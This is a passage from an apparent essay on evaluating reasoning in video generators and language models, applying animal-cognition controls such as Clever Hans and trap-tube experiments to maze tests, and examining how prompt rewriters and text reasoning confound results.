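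Sampling more attempts is also an easy way to look for a hidden ability before turning to training. A video generator may settle on a route early in denoising. If so, starting again from new noise should help more than refining a bad clip.

### When elicitation becomes teaching

If a model still fails, an evaluator can show it examples or train it. These methods are more powerful, but success is harder to interpret because the model may have learned the skill during the test.

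The mildest version puts a solved example in the starting image, next to the new problem, without changing the model's weights. This can make the task clearer, but the model might copy the example. In a maze test, the evaluator can guard against this by choosing examples whose routes would run into a wall in the new maze.

Light fine-tuning changes the model's weights, and Acuaviva and colleagues' experiments showed that just three to 30 examples can teach a model a good deal. An evaluator can limit what the model learns by training it only on the format of the answer. For instance, they could fine-tune a video generator on clips of a circle moving through corridors without branches, then test it on mazes with junctions. The clips would teach it to move the circle and keep the walls intact, but not which way to turn at a junction.

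Reinforcement learning goes further by rewarding the model for good attempts. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Wan-R1*, applied it to the video generator Wan2.2. They first fine-tuned the model on videos of solved mazes. During reinforcement learning, the model made eight clips for each maze, and a program tracked the moving object and compared its path with the best route. The reward combined three measures: whether the whole route was correct, how far the object got before its first mistake, and whether the maze stayed the same. Training then favored clips that scored above the average for their group. (An automated judge had worked badly as a source of rewards, because it gave high scores to confident movement along wrong routes.)

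The table shows how often the model's path exactly matched the best route. Trapfield is a game in which the object has to avoid traps, and Sokoban is a puzzle about pushing boxes.

| Task | Original model | After demonstrations | After reinforcement learning | Same model, new textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular maze | 0% | 33.3% | 61.1% | 31.9% |
| Irregular maze | 0% | 56.9% | 47.9% | 12.3% |
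| 3D maze | 0% | 65.3% | 94.4% | 79.2% |
| Trapfield | 0% | 38.9% | 90.3% | 0% |
| Sokoban | 0% | 4.2% | 30.6% | 0% |

The zeros in the first column are partly due to strict scoring. The original model reached the goal in 32% of the 3D mazes, but never by exactly the best route. Still, reinforcement learning worked poorly without the demonstrations, because the original model almost never produced a clip good enough to earn much reward.

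Liu and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning leads to more general skills than demonstrations alone. Some evidence supports this. A model trained only on easy regular mazes followed the best route in 29% of the hard ones, compared with none after demonstrations alone. But models trained on one type of maze mostly stayed at or near zero on the others, and new textures eliminated the gains on Trapfield. This looks more like teaching a fairly narrow skill than revealing a general one that the original model already had.

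A more direct test would give the original model many more attempts. A model that solves a maze 0.5% of the time needs about 600 attempts for a 95% chance of solving it at least once. If the original model eventually solved most of the mazes that the trained model solves, the training would mainly have made an existing ability more reliable, but if it solved almost none, the training probably added something new. Liu and colleagues gave their trained model up to 16 attempts and found that it beat the demonstration-only model even with one attempt. Luck from repeated sampling therefore does not explain the improvement, but the result does not show what the original model could do.

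### Testing each model through its own interface

Sometimes a model fails because it has no way to receive the instruction. *WorldExam*, published in August 2026, deals with this by translating its 1,474 test cases into the kinds of input that different models accept. The instruction to move forward and then turn right becomes a camera path for one model, a series of key presses for another and a sentence for a third.

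Yang and colleagues divided the tests into two tracks. All 20 models took the static-scene track, which covers camera control and returning to an earlier view. The dynamic-interaction track involves a visible character that moves through the scene, for example by climbing stairs or bumping into an object. Only nine models took this track, because the others could not control such a character reliably or at all. One task, completing a goal described in words, was open only to the seven models that accept language. Yang and colleagues marked unsupported tasks with a dash instead of a zero and did not produce a single ranking across both tracks.

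They also adjusted the size of the inputs. The same number in a camera path can produce a small movement in one model and a large one in another, and large movements are harder because they reveal more of the scene. For each camera-controlled model, they made a trial clip, measured how far a chosen object moved across the frame, and rescaled the input so that the object would move half the frame's width.

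This makes the comparison fairer, but the interface still affects the results. The best action-controlled model scored 55 for moving a character as instructed, compared with 37 for the best language-controlled model. When the character had to affect an object it touched, the best action-controlled score was 34 and the best language-controlled score was 76. Some of the language-controlled systems rewrite prompts before generating a video, which may explain part of their advantage.

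A dash also leaves open whether the model has the ability being tested. A model that accepts only camera paths may have learned a lot about collisions, and another kind of test might reveal it. Leaving a model out of a test can also excuse a real failure. *WorldExam* left one action-controlled model, Hunyuan-GameCraft, out of the dynamic track because its control of a visible character was unreliable. That is reasonable if the aim is to test how the world reacts, but the unreliability is a weakness and should be reported as one.

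### Keeping tuning separate from testing

An evaluator who can change the prompt, the picture, the frame and the number of attempts can keep changing them until the score looks good. Suppose ten prompts all have a true success rate of 30%, and someone tries each on 25 items. If the results are independent, the best prompt will score about 44% on average through luck alone. The same problem affects latent predictors, for example when testers report V-JEPA's result at whichever context length scores best.

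Wiedemer and colleagues describe their results as best-effort estimates made with carefully chosen prompts. Careful prompting is a sensible way to find out whether an ability exists. But if the evaluator chooses the prompt using the same items that produce the final score, the score will tend to be too high, so it may not be a lower bound on ability.

The remedy is to divide the items into a tuning set and a test set. The evaluator can experiment freely on the tuning set, then freeze the prompt, visual style, frame rule, number of attempts and scoring thresholds before running the test set once. Any fine-tuning examples belong in the tuning set. To support a claim that a model can solve mazes in general, the test set should include styles and layouts not used in tuning, since the Trapfield result shows how much can depend on texture. Models in a comparison should also get similar amounts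 of tuning, because otherwise one may score highest only because it was tuned more.

Splitting the items makes each set smaller. With 30 test mazes and a score of 50%, the 95% interval for the true success rate runs from about 33% to 67%. Generating more mazes is usually easy, so most of the effort goes into making the videos.

A report of failure should list the prompts and formats the evaluator tried, the number of clips, and the results on simpler control tasks. If a model fails all 300 new mazes with one clip each, the 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate is about 1%, but that limit applies only to mazes of that kind with that prompt and those settings.

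## How animal researchers tell understanding from cue-following

A model can pass a carefully prepared test by relying on a shortcut cue. Animal researchers have dealt with this problem for more than a century because animals, like models trained on non-text data, cannot explain how they reached an answer. The researchers developed many of their controls after cases in which an animal seemed to understand a task and someone then found another explanation.

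### Clever Hans and the people who knew the answer

The best-known case is Hans, a horse in Berlin that answered questions by tapping his hoof. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, believed Hans could read, count and do arithmetic. In 1904, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst tested the horse.

In *Clever Hans*, Pfungst describes varying whether the questioner knew the answer. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans could know the sum. They then repeated each problem when they knew the answer.

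| Task | Correct when the questioner did not know the answer | Correct when the questioner knew it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a numeral on a card | 8% of 49 tests | 98% of 42 tests |
| Finding a written word in a row | 0 of 12 | 14 of 14 |
| Adding two numbers | 3 of 31 | 29 of 31 |

Pfungst alternated the two kinds of trial. If Hans had simply been tired or distracted, his scores would have fallen in both.

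Hans was evidently getting help from the questioner, so Pfungst tried to find out which sense the horse used to detect it. He fitted Hans with large blinders and had the questioner stand where Hans could hear but not see him. The questioner then stepped into view and repeated the question. Hans answered correctly in 6% of the 35 tests in which he could not see the questioner and in 89% of the 56 in which he could. Hans wore the blinders throughout, so discomfort does not explain the failures.

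Smaller blinders had almost led to the wrong conclusion. In 39 of 108 tests with them, Pfungst could not tell whether Hans had seen around them. Hans answered 72% of these correctly, compared with 24% of the 25 tests in which the blinders definitely blocked his view. Von Osten counted both groups as tests without sight, which would give a success rate of about 53% and suggest that Hans did not need to see anyone. A control like this is useful only if the researcher checks that it removed the cue.

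The cue was a movement of the head. After asking a question, people leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they unknowingly raised their heads very slightly, and Hans stopped. Pfungst confirmed this by controlling his own head movements. Hans made mistakes when Pfungst suppressed the movement, and gave whatever answer Pfungst wanted when he made it on purpose.

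Nobody present should know the answer, including the questioner. Hans gave the correct day of the week for four of 14 dates, but his keeper was nearby and knew those days. The horse failed on more distant dates, which the keeper could not work out. Hans also tended to tap three times whatever the question, so Pfungst gave him little credit when the right answer was three.

In a test of a video model, a prompt can reveal the answer. For example, an evaluator who writes a separate prompt for each maze might unintentionally describe the route. The person who scores the clips can also affect the result by being more generous to the model or condition they expect to do well.

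### The trap-tube and the harmless trap

Hans got his cues from people, but an animal can also get them from the apparatus. In *Lack of comprehension of cause-effect relations in tool-using capuchin monkeys (Cebus apella)*, Visalberghi and Limongelli (1994) gave four capuchin monkeys a tube with a trap in the middle and food to one side of it. The monkeys had to push the food out with a stick. The food came out if they inserted the stick at the end farther from it, but fell into the trap if they used the nearer end.

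Each monkey had 140 trials. Three did no better than chance, but the fourth, Rb, succeeded in 95% of its last 60 trials. Rb could have done this without paying attention to the trap. Because the trap was in the middle, a monkey could succeed by always inserting the stick at the end farther from the food.

Visalberghi and Limongelli therefore moved the trap off-center and placed the food where a monkey following the distance rule would push it into the trap. Rb succeeded in only 20% of these trials. A monkey choosing at random would have succeeded in about half, so the low score is good evidence that Rb was following the rule.

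Researchers also turned the tube upside down, so the trap pointed upward and could not catch anything. They expected an animal that understood the trap to stop avoiding it. But as Seed, Hanus and Call (2011) recount in *Causal Knowledge in Corvids, Primates, and Children*, the animals kept avoiding it, which seemed to show they had only learned a rule about its appearance. A chimpanzee called Megan, for example, inserted the stick at the end farther from the food in 39 of 40 trials.

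This control is flawed because adult humans fail it too. Ten undergraduates took a similar test with chocolates as the reward. They avoided a working trap in all 50 trials where it was possible to do so. When the traps were upside down and the chocolate was nearer one end, they still inserted the stick at the far end in 36 of 40 trials. When the chocolate was exactly in the middle, they chose each end equally often. They seem to have been pushing the chocolate out by the shortest route.

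People also avoid harmless holes for a sensible reason. In another test, 19 students looked at drawings of a table with two rakes, either of which could pull in a reward. One side had a hole placed where it could not catch the reward. Fifteen students chose the side without the hole in one drawing, and 16 did in another. Nearly all of them said this made losing the reward less likely.

Avoiding a harmless trap is weak evidence that an animal does not understand traps, because the animal loses nothing by avoiding it. Indifference to the trap is also hard to interpret, since an animal might see the inverted tube as an unfamiliar object and choose at random.

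An evaluator could run into the same problem with a maze. Suppose the prompt allows the circle to cross blue walls, and the model still moves it around them. The route is legal, so the evaluator cannot tell whether the model ignored the rule. A better maze would block every route that does not cross a blue wall, so that a model that ignores the rule will fail.

### Two traps and new versions of the task

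A better version of the trap-tube has two traps, only one of which can stop the animal from getting the food. An animal that avoids anything resembling a trap has no way to choose between the two ends, and it loses the food if it chooses wrong.

In *Investigating Physical Cognition in Rooks Corvus frugilegus* (2006), Seed, Tebbich and colleagues gave this task to eight rooks, which are not tool users. Seven solved it, and all seven also succeeded when the researchers changed the appearance of the apparatus. They were then given two more versions, designed so that no single visual feature marked the right choice throughout. Six of the seven failed these, and one female passed both.

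Her success is unlikely to be luck. If a guessing bird had a 5% chance of passing each of the two harder tests, the chance that at least one bird in seven would pass both would be less than 2%. Even so, Seed, Tebbich and colleagues call her result only suggestive, because she may have worked out an abstract rule without understanding the forces involved. If they had stopped after changing the tube's appearance, they might have credited all seven rooks with an ability that six did not show.

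New Caledonian crows make tools in the wild, so one might expect them to do better. *Folk Physics for Crows?* (Taylor, 2020) reviews a set of 2009 experiments in which three of six crows learned to solve a trap-tube. These three kept succeeding after researchers removed irrelevant features, such as a blue rim around the hole. They also stopped avoiding the hole when the tube was upside down.

Finally, the three crows solved the *trap-table*, in which a bird chooses between two pieces of food, one of which will fall into a hole if pulled. The table looks very different from the tube but involves the same danger. Eight crows that had never seen the tube had 20 trials each on the table, and none beat chance. This makes it unlikely that crows avoid holes by instinct.

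The researchers saw these results as evidence of causal reasoning. But the same three crows failed a test using a tube with two holes, where only one hole had a base and could trap the food. Taylor thought the crows had learned to keep food away from holes without understanding that gravity was the reason. A bird that understood why holes matter should also have noticed the base.

Taylor nevertheless warns against concluding that crows cannot reason about unseen causes. Results in this field depend heavily on task design. For instance, animals did much better on the trap-tube when they could pull the food toward them instead of having to push it away.

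A *transfer test* is a new version of a task in which a suspected cue no longer helps. How much it shows depends on which cues it removes. Seed, Hanus and Call describe experiments in which animals could get food by pulling an unbroken piece of material but not a broken one. Tamarins that had learned this mostly kept choosing correctly when researchers changed the material's color, texture and shape. Pigeons failed when the color and shape changed, so they had probably learned what the correct piece looked like. But a tamarin could have passed nearly all the tests by avoiding any visible gap between itself and the food.

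Researchers assume that a transfer task is similar enough to earlier tasks for the animal to make sense of it, yet different enough to require higher-order reasoning. Povinelli and Henley (2020) raise the more general objection that there is no principled way to strike this balance.

The objection is strongest when someone treats a single transfer test as proof of understanding, and weaker when the evaluator says in advance which cue each test removes. For example, changing a maze's colors can show whether a video model relies on color, and making the correct route narrower than the dead ends can show whether it relies on width. A model that passes both tests is not relying on color or width, though it might still use some other cue.

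### Counterbalancing and first trials

*Counterbalancing* means spreading irrelevant features evenly across the correct answers. In the trap-table experiment with eight crows, the researchers placed the trap on the left or right at random, so a bird that always chose the left would be correct in about half of the trials.

Habits such as preferring one side can also hide an ability. *Recent developments in parrot cognition*, a review, suggests that a side preference may have masked any understanding parrots have of the trap-tube, and describes a redesigned table meant to reduce the problem.

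In a set of mazes, the goal might be in the bottom right corner more often than anywhere else. An evaluator can correct for this by rotating each maze in quarter turns and mirroring each rotation, which gives eight versions. Comparing success rates across the versions will show whether a model succeeds mostly when the goal is at the bottom right.

Researchers also counterbalance the order of tests. Seed, Hanus and Call gave children and apes a choice between a whole string and a broken one, each attached to a reward. In one version the strings were visible. In the other, a cover hid the middle of the strings, and a second pair of strings stuck on top showed which one was broken. Five of six children aged five and a half solved the covered version after solving the visible one. When the covered version came first, only one child of that age solved it. If every child had started with the visible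 strings, the researchers would have overestimated how easily children use the cue on the cover.

An animal can also learn during the test itself, so researchers look at its first trial on a new version. In *Comprehension of cause-effect relations in a tool-using task by chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, Limongelli, Boysen and Visalberghi (1995) found that two chimpanzees could solve the trap-tube. They used an off-center trap to check whether the chimpanzees followed the distance rule, as Rb did, and concluded that the chimpanzees did not.

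The individual trials leave some doubt about this. One chimpanzee's only mistake came on the first trial. The other made three mistakes in 30 trials, the earliest on the second trial. Both could have started with the distance rule and abandoned it after an error or two.

One animal's first trial is weak evidence, because a guess between two ends is right half the time. Researchers therefore have to combine first trials from several animals. If eight animals each guess once, the chance that at least seven are right is 3.5%.

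### Looking for predicted mistakes

Rb's 20% score with the off-center trap was informative because the distance rule predicts exactly those mistakes. *The signature-testing approach to mapping biological and artificial intelligences* (Taylor, Bastos and colleagues, 2022) recommends designing experiments around such predictions. In *success testing*, researchers mainly ask whether a subject solves a problem. This doesn't show how the subject solves it, because different cognitive processes can produce the same behavior. In *signature testing*, researchers look for the errors and biases that a particular process would cause.

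In one example from Taylor's review, crows that had learned to push a platform with their beaks dropped stones on it when researchers moved it out of reach. They may have understood that the platform needs a certain amount of force, or only that something has to touch it, in which case they should not care about weight. When researchers offered heavy objects that worked and light ones that didn't, none of the crows that solved the task preferred the heavy ones.

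*Using the Aesop's Fable Paradigm to Investigate Causal Understanding of Water Displacement* reports that crows quickly learned to tell heavy objects from light ones in another task, where they dropped objects into water to bring food within reach. Crows can therefore use weight in some circumstances, so an inability to judge it is a less likely explanation for their indifference to weight in the platform task.

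An evaluator could use a signature test to find out how a video generator solves mazes. Suppose the suspected shortcut is to move the circle toward the goal whenever possible. A model that does this should do badly when the correct route starts by leading away from the goal, and it should often end up in dead ends that point toward the goal. If the model does equally well whether the correct route starts toward the goal or away from it, in mazes with the same length and number of branches, this shortcut is an unlikely explanation.

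### Morgan's canon

When the evidence fits two explanations, animal researchers often appeal to *Morgan's canon*, a rule that the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed in the 1890s. Under this rule, researchers should not explain an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one could account for it. In Hans's case, they would favor a learned response to head movements over arithmetic. The rule protects against the common habit of seeing human thoughts in animals.

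The main objection to the canon is that it assumes the lower explanation is more likely without giving a reason. It can also be unclear which explanation is simpler. *Position: Principles of Animal Cognition to Improve LLM Evaluations* (Rane, Kirkman and colleagues, 2025) discusses chimpanzees that learned, with more than 90% accuracy, to choose the picture matching one they had just seen. Further controls showed that they had learned 17 separate rules about which picture to choose in which case. Learning by association counts as a lower faculty than grasping the idea of a match, but an explanation with 17 rules is more complicated than an explanation with one rule.

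Explanations based on simple association can also be wrong. Seed, Hanus and Call used the string task to test whether apes only learn that a visible gap means no food. Eight of twelve chimpanzees and bonobos solved the task when they could see the strings. None solved the covered version in 100 trials, even though the strings on the cover had the same gap in the same place. Apes that had only learned to avoid the sight of a gap should have solved both versions, so the result counts against that explanation, although the cover might have made the task harder in some other way, for example by hiding how the strings moved.

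Experiments with crows support the same conclusion. According to *Using the Aesop's Fable Paradigm*, crows chose large objects and water-filled tubes when these helped them raise the water level. They then failed to use the same features as arbitrary signs of where food was hidden.

It is therefore better to treat the simple explanation as another hypothesis that needs evidence. If a video generator solves mazes by recalling similar ones from its training data, its success rate should fall as the mazes become less familiar. An evaluator can test that prediction, and should not accept the explanation just because it credits the model with less ability.

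Computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* describes a publication bias against negative results. A correct but disappointing explanation may therefore receive less attention than an exciting one.

### Proposals to test AI this way

Rane and colleagues want evaluators of language models to adopt five principles from animal research:

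- Design controls as if trying to prove the claim wrong.
- Vary the materials to see whether the ability holds up.
- Study the types of failure as well as the success rate.
- Keep claims about behavior separate from claims about the mechanism behind it.
- Adapt the test to the subject, so that irrelevant demands do not cause it to fail.

One suggestion is to borrow the label "functional" from animal research, where it describes what a behavior achieves without specifying the mechanism behind it. Adult meerkats give their pups injured prey and do so less as the pups grow older. Researchers can call this functional teaching without claiming that meerkats know what their pups have yet to learn. An evaluator could likewise report functional maze solving in a video generator before knowing how it finds the route.

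Rane and colleagues tested their principles on *transitive inference*, which means working out that A is bigger than C from knowing that A is bigger than B and B is bigger than C. A draft of their paper reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o answered all the simplest questions correctly. With longer lists, it scored 97% when animals were in their true order of size, 92% when random strings of characters replaced the animals, and 78% when the order of the animals was reversed. Knowledge of real animals probably helped when the order was true and hurt when it was reversed.

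They then used a version from animal research that did not mention size. They arranged seven unrelated words in a hidden order and showed GPT-4o only neighboring pairs. It picked a word from each pair and received feedback. After 60 such trials, it had to choose between words it had not seen together, such as the second and the sixth. Each of these had been correct in some pairs and wrong in others, so remembering which words had been correct was not enough. GPT-4o scored 40%, while guessing would give about 50%.

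The study also shows a limit of signature tests. When humans, pigeons and macaques learn the order of a long series, they find it easier to compare items that are far apart. GPT-4o showed the same pattern when the questions were about size. Someone who had looked only at that pattern might have credited GPT-4o with a general capacity for transitive inference, which the results from the version with feedback did not support. GPT-4o is far behind today's models, so the study is now more useful as an example of method than as evidence about what language models can do.

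Rane and colleagues also discuss an experiment in which pigeons trained on a small set of pictures, such as 24, memorized the individual answers. With larger sets of up to 768 pictures, they used a general rule. A video model fine-tuned on a few examples to learn a format before testing may similarly memorize them, so a failure on new examples does not prove that it could not have learned the rule.

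Mitchell proposed six principles in a keynote at NeurIPS 2025. They overlap with the other list, but she gives more weight to researchers' own biases and to publishing negative results. She also stresses that checking a claim can take many years, as it did in a dispute about infants.

In 2007, researchers reported that infants preferred a puppet that helped a climber up a hill to one that pushed the climber down. In 2012, another group noticed that the climber had bounced at the top after being helped. They varied when it bounced and found that infants tended to choose the puppet from the bouncing episode. When the climber bounced in both episodes, the infants had no preference. The 2007 study's first author replied in 2015 that changes to the puppet show could have hidden the climber's goal. In 2024, a replication by 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

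This history matters for video because two clips meant to differ in one respect often differ in several. An evaluator comparing clips of possible and impossible events should check that one does not also contain more movement.

Voudouris and colleagues are equally concerned about tests that hide an ability. Language models have done badly at arithmetic with large numbers partly because they process text in chunks, which can divide a number in awkward places. Their scores rose sharply when researchers reduced this problem. Many video generators compress frames before processing them, which might similarly erase a thin maze wall.

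The Animal-AI Environment applies this approach to artificial agents. It is a simulated three-dimensional arena where an agent searches for food-like rewards in tasks adapted from animal experiments. One task might require the agent to go around a transparent barrier, and another to remember where a reward went out of sight. Because the arena is simulated, an evaluator can move a wall or swap two colors without changing anything else.

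The environment is meant for agents that act, so a video generator cannot take these tests directly. An evaluator could instead give the generator a picture of the arena and ask for a clip in which the agent reaches the food. With an action-conditioned world model, the evaluator could check whether the model predicts that the barrier stops the agent when it walks into it.

### Where the comparison with animals breaks down

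A model is easier to test than an animal in some ways. It doesn't get tired, and if its weights stay fixed and each clip starts from a clean context, nothing carries over between trials, so every clip is a first trial. Order effects return only if the evaluator fine-tunes the model, puts earlier examples in its input or continues the same simulation.

Copies of a model also allow closer comparisons. Pfungst had to alternate conditions between trials because he could not test Hans twice under identical circumstances. An evaluator with access to a diffusion model can start two clips from the same random noise and change only the suspected cue. Users of a commercial service may not have this control, and the company might update the model during an experiment.

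A large number of trials can create false confidence, though. A researcher can learn a lot about one crow from a thousand trials without learning how other crows would behave, and the same is true of an evaluator who has a thousand clips from one model.

Large samples also make trivial differences statistically significant. With 10,000 clips in each of two conditions and success rates near 50%, a difference of two percentage points is nearly three times its standard error. It may still be too small to matter, so the evaluator should report the effect size.

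The greatest disadvantage of using these tests on models is that the training data may already include them. A video generator, for example, may have trained on recordings of the trap-tube experiment, which no rook had seen.

Changing the tube's colors would not solve this, because the familiar movement would still be correct. A better test looks like the published one but has a different answer. For instance, the evaluator could cover the familiar trap with a solid plate and open a new hole on the other side of the food. A model that reproduced the familiar movement would lose the food.

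Similarities between a model and a person are also harder to interpret than similarities between a person and another primate. Humans and chimpanzees share much of their evolutionary history, so similar mistakes may well have a similar cause. A video generator has a very different structure and learned from recordings that humans made. It could reproduce a human pattern of errors because that pattern is common in its training data.

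Most of the controls still carry over with some changes, as the following table shows.

| Control in animal research | What it helps to rule out | Equivalent for a video model |
|---|---|---|
| The questioner does not know the answer | Unintended hints | Use the same prompt for every maze, and hide from the scorer which model or condition produced each clip |
| Blinders | Dependence on a particular source of information | Remove the suspected cue from the image, and check that no trace of it remains |
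| Giving the cue on purpose | A mistaken guess about which cue matters | Attach the cue to a wrong route and see whether the model follows it |
| Counterbalancing | Preferences for a side, position or color | Rotate and mirror each maze, and vary the colors independently of the answer |
| First trials | Learning during the test | Start each clip from a clean context, without feedback or further training |
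| Two traps, only one of which works | Avoidance of anything that looks like a trap | Pair two scenes that look almost the same but need different solutions |
| Transfer tests | Dependence on the original materials | Keep the rule, and remove one named cue at a time |
| Signature tests | Other processes that produce the same successes | Predict which mazes a given shortcut would fail, then compare the errors |

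## Checking that the video model, and not a language model, solved the task

A commercial video generator can get its answers from a language model inside the same product. Many of these products include a *prompt rewriter*, a language model that expands the user's instruction before the video network receives it. If the rewriter also receives the starting image, it can work out the answer and put it in the new prompt. In a maze test, it might add that the circle moves right, goes down at the second opening and then turns left. The video network would then only have to draw that route, and the clip would look the same as if the network had found the route itself.

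### The Gemini check on Veo 3

Veo's prompt rewriter uses Gemini to add details such as camera motions and sound effects, according to Google Cloud's *Turn off Veo on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's prompt rewriter*. The instructions for turning it off list only Veo 2. Runware, which offers Veo through its own interface, says the rewriter is always active on Veo 3. Google returns the rewritten prompt only if the original has fewer than 30 words, so an evaluator who writes a longer prompt cannot see what the video network received.

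Wiedemer and colleagues treated the video model and the language model that rewrites its prompts as a single system. They acknowledged that the language model probably solved some tasks, including Sudoku. For three important tasks (robot navigation, mazes and symmetry), they gave the image to Gemini 2.5 Pro without the video model and found that it could not reliably solve them.

This makes it less likely that the rewriter solved those three tasks by itself, but it doesn't rule out a large contribution. In its instructions, Google does not name the version of Gemini that rewrites prompts, so it may differ from the one used in the check. The rewriter could also help without solving the whole problem, for example by describing where the walls are.

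Even an unreliable rewriter could produce a high score over ten attempts. Suppose it writes a new prompt each time and includes a correct route in 15% of them, and the video network follows a correct route 80% of the time when given one. The system would succeed on 12% of attempts without the video network planning anything. If all mazes were equally hard, its pass@10 score would be 1 − 0.88¹⁰, or about 72%, not far below Veo 3's 78%. A better check would give Gemini ten attempts per maze too.

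### Switching off the rewriter

Some video generators let users turn the rewriter off. Tong, Mou and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking with Video*, used this option on another generator after getting surprising results from OpenAI's Sora-2, whose rewriter they could not control. Sora-2 had spoken the right answer to 98.9% of a set of school math problems. But of 115 correct answers they examined from their text-based tests, only 14% came with fully correct written working, and 43% came with working that was unreadable or wrong. This suggested that the answers came from somewhere other than the written working.

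They then tested Wan 2.5, a video generator from Alibaba, with its rewriter on and off. Chu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Pixel is All You Need*, did the same with the newer Wan 3.0. They put each question in a picture of a card with an empty answer box and gave the same instruction for every card. The table shows how often the last frame contained the right answer.

| Model and test | Rewriter off | Rewriter on |
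|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.5, school math (GSM8K) | 0% | 78.4% |
| Wan 2.5, general knowledge (MMLU) | 0% | 74.1% |
| Wan 2.5, questions with pictures (MMMU) | 2% | 47% |
| Wan 3.0, questions printed on cards | 0% | 83.3% |

Chu and colleagues also used the same random seed in both conditions, so the rewriter was the only difference between them. Their result shows that leaving the solution out of the prompt is not a sufficient safeguard, because the rewriter could read the card even though the fixed instruction contained no information about the answer.

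Turning off the rewriter removes helpful wording along with the answer. Google warns that videos may look worse and follow the prompt less closely without it. Chu and colleagues instead kept the rewritten prompt and deleted only the answer. The video generator MiniMax-H3 scored 98.3% with the full rewritten prompt. Once they deleted the answer, it scored 0% on arithmetic and factual questions, where the answer cannot be copied from the card, so clearer wording does not explain its success.

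A language model can remain in the system even with the rewriter off. Many generators use one as a *text encoder*, which turns the prompt into numbers for the network that makes the picture. Chu and colleagues decoded the numbers that the text encoder in the image editor Qwen-Image-2.1 produced for 150 factual questions. For 140 of them, the first part of the correct answer was among the ten most likely continuations, yet the editor wrote no correct answers. Its image network did not use the information available from the encoder, but another network might.

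These experiments are strong evidence about questions in words but weaker evidence about mazes, because a rewriter can pass on the answer to a math problem in one number but would need many precise directions to describe a route through a maze. Chu and colleagues did not test the existing generators on mazes. They trained small networks from scratch with only images as input and output, and these learned to draw routes through grids of up to 5×5 cells. Maze solving was a training target, so it does not count as an unanticipated ability, but the result shows that a network can learn it without a language model.

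Sora-2's results on visual puzzles also look different from its math results. On the school math problems, its spoken answer was right more often than its last frame. On a visual puzzle called Arc Connect, the spoken answer was right 12% of the time, while a majority vote over frames from the same clip was right 68% of the time. If the rewriter had solved the puzzle, one would expect the spoken answer to be right more often. This is only suggestive, because the average gap across all 21 puzzles of this kind was smaller, at 28% for speech and 40% for frames.

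Open-weight models, which researchers can download and run themselves, allow more direct tests. *Demystifying Video Reasoning* (2026) reports that diffusion models draw several possible routes through a maze early in denoising and drop most of them later. That would be surprising if the prompt had already specified the route.

The problem is likely to grow as developers deliberately build prompt rewriters that solve tasks. In *From Evaluation to Enhancement*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a rewriter called Vid-PRE to work out a task's rules and goal from the image, leaving the video generator to render the result. They first trained it on about 20,000 examples of reasoning and finished prompts, then used reinforcement learning that scored only the text. Vid-PRE substantially improved the reasoning scores of several generators without changing them. A new product may therefore score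 higher because its rewriter is better, even if its video model is unchanged.

### MazeBench and the search in text

The check with Gemini 2.5 Pro is also out of date, because language models have become much better at mazes. In the 2025 tests by Tong, Mou and colleagues, Sora-2 solved 13.3% of the mazes, while GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved none. A few months later, several language models did well on a different set of mazes.

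That set was MazeBench, which Rodríguez Salgado (2026) introduced in *From Pixels to BFS*. (BFS is breadth-first search, an algorithm that checks every position one step from the start, then every position two steps away, and so on.) MazeBench contains 110 maze images, from 5×5 to 20×20 cells, 31 of which have no route to the goal. A model must output whether a route exists, the length of the shortest one and every move. Any mistake counts as a failure, and the model cannot use tools.

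Rodríguez Salgado ran most of the tests in March 2026 and added Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in April. The paper reports 19 model configurations, but its main results list 21. The table shows how many of the 100 core mazes some models solved with different reasoning budgets, which control how much text a model can write before it answers.

| Model | No added reasoning | Low | Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
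| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 92 | 96 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 | 85 | 91 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | not tested | 31 | 29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 | 2 | not tested |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, which always reasons before answering, solved 79 mazes. Without added reasoning, GPT-5.5 solved 15%, but eight of its successes were on mazes with few or no walls. It solved only seven of the other 92.

According to Rodríguez Salgado, the models first copied the image into a grid of text and then searched the grid step by step. In the quoted transcripts, which come from Claude models, the model lists the contents of each row, tries a path, hits a wall and goes back. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did this even when told not to build a grid or run a search. The evidence for GPT-5.5 is less direct. Its score rose sharply with more reasoning, and at the medium setting it used about 2,200 tokens (short pieces of text) for each maze it solved.

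Another experiment separated reading the maze from searching it. When Rodríguez Salgado replaced the images with correct text grids, Sonnet 4.6's success rate rose from 6% to 80% and Opus 4.7's from 31% to 90%. Sonnet had a low reasoning budget with the grids and none in the 6% run, but the budget doesn't explain the improvement, because Sonnet solved only 2% of the images with a low budget. The Claude models could search a maze well but often misread the picture. In one case, both Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 mistook an 8×8 maze for a 10×10 one.

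GPT-5.5 answered four of ten extra 20×20-cell mazes correctly. Three of those four had no route, and it found a correct path in only one of the seven mazes that did. Rodríguez Salgado attributes the failures to searches that became too long for the token budget. That fits two of the six failures, in which GPT-5.5 reached the limit. In three others, it gave the correct path length but the wrong moves, so a larger budget might not have been enough.

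OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since these tests. An evaluator who wants to show that a language model could not have solved a maze should therefore repeat the check with a current model and a large reasoning budget. The rewriter's reasoning budget also matters, because a rewriter that has to respond immediately may perform closer to GPT-5.5's 15% than to its 96%.

### Is searching a text grid a shortcut?

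Searching a grid works for any maze that the model has copied correctly, including one with an unusual layout or no route, so it does not depend on a shortcut cue. It also counts as reasoning, because it combines many constraints to find something that isn't visible in the picture. A programmer would probably solve the problem the same way.

Rodríguez Salgado objects that step-by-step search is not humanlike spatial planning, since people trace a route by eye within seconds. That may be true, but the study did not time any people. People also sometimes solve mazes by trying a path and going back, so step-by-step search alone does not distinguish the model's planning from a human's.

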